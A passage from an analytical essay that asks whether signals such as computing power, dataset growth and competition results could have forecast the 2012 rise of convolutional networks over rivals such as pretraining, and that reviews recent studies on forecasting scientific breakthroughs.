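The first part is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalizes the use of catalogue entries, which pushes most of the amounts to exactly zero. A larger λ makes the description simpler but the copy less accurate.

| Signal at the end of 2011 | Support vector machines | Sparse coding | Part-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Probably present: graphics-card training since 2008 | Partial: gain uncertain | Partial: gain uncertain |
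| Dataset growth | Present | Present | Present |
| Wins in other fields | Present: widely used across machine learning | Partial | Absent: designed for images |
| Competition results | Present: ImageNet | Present: a transfer-learning contest | Present: PASCAL VOC |
| Hiring and funding | Partial: company teams at NEC and Xerox | Partial | Partial |
| Improvement with size | Present: longer feature lists helped | Probably present: similar systems improved | Partial |

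Support vector machines do nearly as well as neural networks on this list, but they are an awkward example because they already dominated the field and could hardly break through in it. Sparse coding is a fairer comparison because it was newer. Bengio's laboratory had success in two transfer-learning contests in 2011, and won the second with a version of sparse coding. Yet by the end of 2014 convolutional networks had replaced all three rivals at the top of the ImageNet contest.

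The broader signals no longer favor a breakthrough if the rivals count as three more failures. Competition results were then present in four of the five failures. Laplace's rule gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, for failures and still 2/3 for breakthroughs, so the ratio of the breakthrough probability to the failure probability is 0.93. Dataset growth gives the same ratio if it was present in one false dawn.

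It is a little unfair to treat the rivals as separate failures, because only one method could become the main one and the success of neural networks meant that the others had to lose. Still, signals such as more data and cheaper computing didn't help predict which method would win, though they may have made it likelier that some method would soon make a large advance.

The stricter speech test does better here, because its ratio rises from 2.7 to 4 when support vector machines and sparse coding are added as failures. Neither seems to have produced a comparable gain in speech recognition. Part-based detectors should not count, since nobody would use them to recognise speech.

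### The signals favoured the wrong kind of network

The calculations so far cover neural networks as a whole, but a laboratory or investor in 2011 had to choose a particular kind. The main choice was between convolutional networks trained only on labelled images, like AlexNet, and the pretrained networks that many deep learning researchers preferred.

| Signal at the end of 2011 | Convolutional networks trained only on labels | Pretrained networks |
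|---|---|---|
| Computing | Present | Present |
| Dataset growth | Present: ImageNet's labels | Present: far more unlabelled images on the web |
| Wins in other fields | Absent | Present: speech |
| Competition results | Present: traffic signs | Present: transfer learning |
| Hiring and funding | Partial: some money for convolutional networks | Present: DARPA and Google |
| Improvement with size | Partial | Present: speech |

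Anyone who picked the method with the most signals at the end of 2011 would have picked pretraining, which had all six. The method that won had three in full and two in part.

Small datasets had made pretraining look essential. Slides by LeCun, Ponce and Hebert for a panel discussion, apparently from 2008, compare two ways of training the same convolutional network on the small photograph collection Caltech-101. The network classified 20% of the test pictures correctly when trained on labels alone, and 54% when it first learned its filters from unlabelled images. About 90 photographs per category provided too few labels to train the filters well.

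The same slides contain evidence for a different explanation, that the convolutional network scored poorly without pretraining partly because it used the S-shaped sigmoid. Both versions of the network used it, and in a simpler system with one layer of filters, replacing the sigmoid with the absolute value raised accuracy from 16% to 51%. The sigmoid may therefore have lowered the network's score too. AlexNet used max(0, x), which is similar to the absolute value. A reader in 2008 had little reason to single out this result, and the 54% was more striking.

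By June 2012 the evidence against pretraining was stronger, but it had not changed the usual account. Bengio and colleagues call layer-by-layer pretraining a central idea of the "breakthrough" of 2006. They write that ordinary gradient descent is generally not enough to train deep networks, although the Toronto team trained AlexNet that way. In a footnote they say that the excellent digit results Cireşan's group had achieved without pretraining "appear contradictory". They discuss better starting weights and rectified units, so they had most of the right ingredients, but they didn't expect those to be sufficient.

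Lists made later can make progress look steadier than it was. In slides for a June 2013 workshop, LeCun (2013) credits a revolution in object recognition to convolutional networks, first those with some unsupervised training in 2009 and 2010, then purely supervised ones in 2012. But systems using hand-designed features led PASCAL VOC in 2009 and 2010 and won the first ImageNet contest.

### What people wrote before the result

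DARPA made its case for a deep learning programme in April 2009, and The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) quotes it at length. DARPA argued that support vector machines and two-layer networks were "shallow", and that a shallow system that had learned to recognise horses would have to start almost from scratch on cows, with a large new set of labelled pictures. It said a deep system could learn the general concept of a furry, four-legged animal from unlabelled photographs, and would then need far fewer labels to learn about cows.

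DARPA was right that depth would matter and that layers could build up useful general features. It wrongly expected the advance to come from needing fewer labels. That mistake was understandable because, according to Alspector and Dietterich, the best example of learning in a deep system at that time was Hinton's deep belief net, which relied on pretraining.

Funding was modest. Wired (2010) reported that LeCun and his New York University colleague Rob Fergus had $2 million from DARPA over four years to build software that could learn to identify objects without supervision. Six weeks into the project, a demonstration system could already tell a reporter from other people in the room after one look through a webcam, but this did not test whether it could handle a thousand categories. In his slides from the previous month, *Learning Deep Hierarchies of Visual Features*, LeCun (2010) wrote,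 "Given features, we know how to train good classifiers." The next step was to learn the features.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, published one of the few forecasts that gave a date. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) noted that graphics cards had made training large deep belief networks about 100 times as fast, and concluded that computing power would no longer be the main obstacle to general AI. Legg guessed that some mixture of deep belief networks and several other methods would produce a powerful model of the world within ten years. He was right about the hardware and roughly right about the direction, but his list of methods was long and did not include convolutional networks. A ten-year forecast was also much easier to get right than one that named 2012, three years away.

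*Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* is mostly about human-level AI, for which Legg gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that equally well-informed people would give very different ranges, so to be that confident, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. The same objection applied to any forecaster who felt sure about neural networks in 2011, since most vision researchers knew the field well and disagreed.

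A 2011 blog post about that year's ICML, the machine learning conference, appears on the same page as the later post *Deep Learning 2012*. It says that the conference had four separate sessions on neural networks and that researchers were openly using the word "neural" again. "Maybe it's too early to call", it says, but neural networks seemed to be making a comeback. Its highlights included results that made depth look less important, such as the success of single-layer networks and of convolutional designs with random, untrained filters.

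In December 2011 the US intelligence research agency IARPA asked researchers for ideas about a possible programme on machine learning. According to *IARPA Seeking Machine Learning Breakthroughs* (Gianchandani, 2011), the agency thought that useful systems would need significant innovations. It listed deep belief nets as one possible source, along with clustering, one-shot learning, human advisers and several other approaches, but not convolutional networks. It also asked how long progress would take. IARPA was well informed and looking for a breakthrough, yet three weeks before the cut-off date it treated deep networks as one option among many.

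Opinions of neural networks were still divided in 2012. LeCun's group submitted a paper to CVPR, the leading vision conference, on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel in a scene. The reviews were so negative that LeCun complained publicly. *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, by Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, presented the work at ICML the same year. The CVPR complaint came from an angry author and concerned only one set of reviews. But machine learning reviewers accepted work that vision reviewers had disliked a few months earlier, so the two fields apparently had quite different expectations of neural networks.

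*Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post by a Google engineer, made the most confident prediction. It argues that computation had become the main limit on machine learning, which had not been true while support vector machines dominated, and that the new research had a "meaningful chance" of matching biological learning. It also mentions that Hinton had just presented dropout, one of the techniques in AlexNet. But its main evidence was a network that had learned its features without labels.

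None of these documents gives a probability that neural networks would take over vision by 2014, and there seems to have been no survey on the question at the time. The computed forecasts of 10% to 35% fit the documents' general tone, which is that neural networks had a serious chance but were far from certain to succeed. This is a weak check, because a forecast of 50% would not clearly contradict the documents either. The documents also probably overstate how optimistic people were, since someone who expected nothing from neural networks had little reason to write a post about them.

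### Trying the signals on new cases

More cases would help, and the number needed depends on how well the signal separates breakthroughs from false dawns. Suppose a signal appears before two-thirds of breakthroughs and a quarter of false dawns. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error with about ten cases of each. If the signal appears before half of the false dawns, as most of the signals here may, that would take about 70 of each.

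Artificial intelligence has not had 70 breakthroughs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes fundamental conceptual advances as rare and hard to predict, partly because there is so little data on them. A larger test would have to include other technologies. AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in many of them, and these could provide some of the successes. Someone would still have to find comparable failures and record the signals for both.

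Support vector machines would be a good first addition, because their rise in the 1990s didn't depend on new hardware or a sudden growth in data. Adding a second breakthrough that lacked the computing signal would lower that signal's ratio from 1.3 to exactly 1. The definition of success would need a small change, because support vector machines never clearly led the digit benchmark.

Whoever chooses the cases should select them by how much interest they attracted early on, before looking up what happened. The coders should use only documents dated before each cut-off and write down a probability for every case. A standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. An overconfident forecaster would score better on a test made up only of successes. For example, forecasting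 21% before AlexNet scores 0.62, better than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%. But if only one surge in ten succeeds and the signals are useless, always forecasting 21% gives an average score of 0.10, worse than the 0.09 for always forecasting 10%.

Checking ordinary years as well would show how often the six signals are present when nothing much is about to happen. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of AI developments and the public response to them, ran a similar check on reactions to milestones. It tested whether four milestones of 2022 caused detectable breaks in its data, using the other eight months of that year as placebos. February, a placebo month, ranked first, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th of 12. One of the eight placebo months would rank first two-thirds of the time by chance, so February's rank alone means little. The low rank of ChatGPT's month is a clearer warning.

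*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to a test of early signals across many cases. It took 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024 and looked for research directions that had been obscure between 2019 and 2023 and then grown. A candidate had to start from a low level, keep growing, and be at least 20% more common in 2024 than in its best earlier year. The study found 125 candidates and kept 66 after a manual check. It then gave AI systems the name of each topic and asked them for the topic's early signals, using only evidence from before 2024.

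The best of seven systems had an F1 score of 10.1% out of a possible 100%. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of true signals it finds. The systems often gave plausible answers that were too broad or slightly off the topic. The result is poor, especially because the task was easier than real forecasting. The systems started with information about which topics would succeed, and recent models such as GPT-5.4 had probably been trained on text from after the cut-off. *BackTrend* also has no failed topics, so it can't measure false alarms, and Zhou and colleagues used growth in 2024 to decide what counted as a signal.

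Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, report much better results on a different task. They built a network of research concepts in quantum computing, linking any two that appeared together in enough papers, and trained a model to predict which new links would form one to five years later. They repeated the test for robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. The model's AUC was about 0.95, meaning that given one random pair of concepts that later became linked and one that did not, it ranked the first higher about 95% of the time.

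Maillart and colleagues say clearly that a new link is not a breakthrough. Many links form every year, and few lead to anything important. The method would also have had a problem with AlexNet, because researchers had been writing about neural networks and image recognition together since the 1980s, so the link existed before both false dawns. The model also predicts how strong a link will become, and that prediction would be more useful to test on 2011.

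A much larger study found no warning of AlexNet in one broad measure of attention. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the papers were on the same keywords. It is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat through 2012 and began to rise only in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, going from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Lu and colleagues conclude that neither publication data nor peer reviews reliably show where the next breakthrough will start. But their measure covers all of computer science, so the few hundred people working on deep networks in 2011 could hardly have affected it.

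A live test would avoid hindsight because forecasters would choose the signals before anyone knew the outcome. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offers some candidates. Interviewers asked AI researchers what evidence would considerably change their minds about AI taking over AI research, and 22 of the transcripts cover this. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. One participant suggested a system that could write 10,000 lines of code with every line correct, and another suggested a tenfold boost to researchers' productivity. The coding test would be fairly easy to check once someone had specified the task, but the productivity test would need an agreed way to measure a researcher's output.
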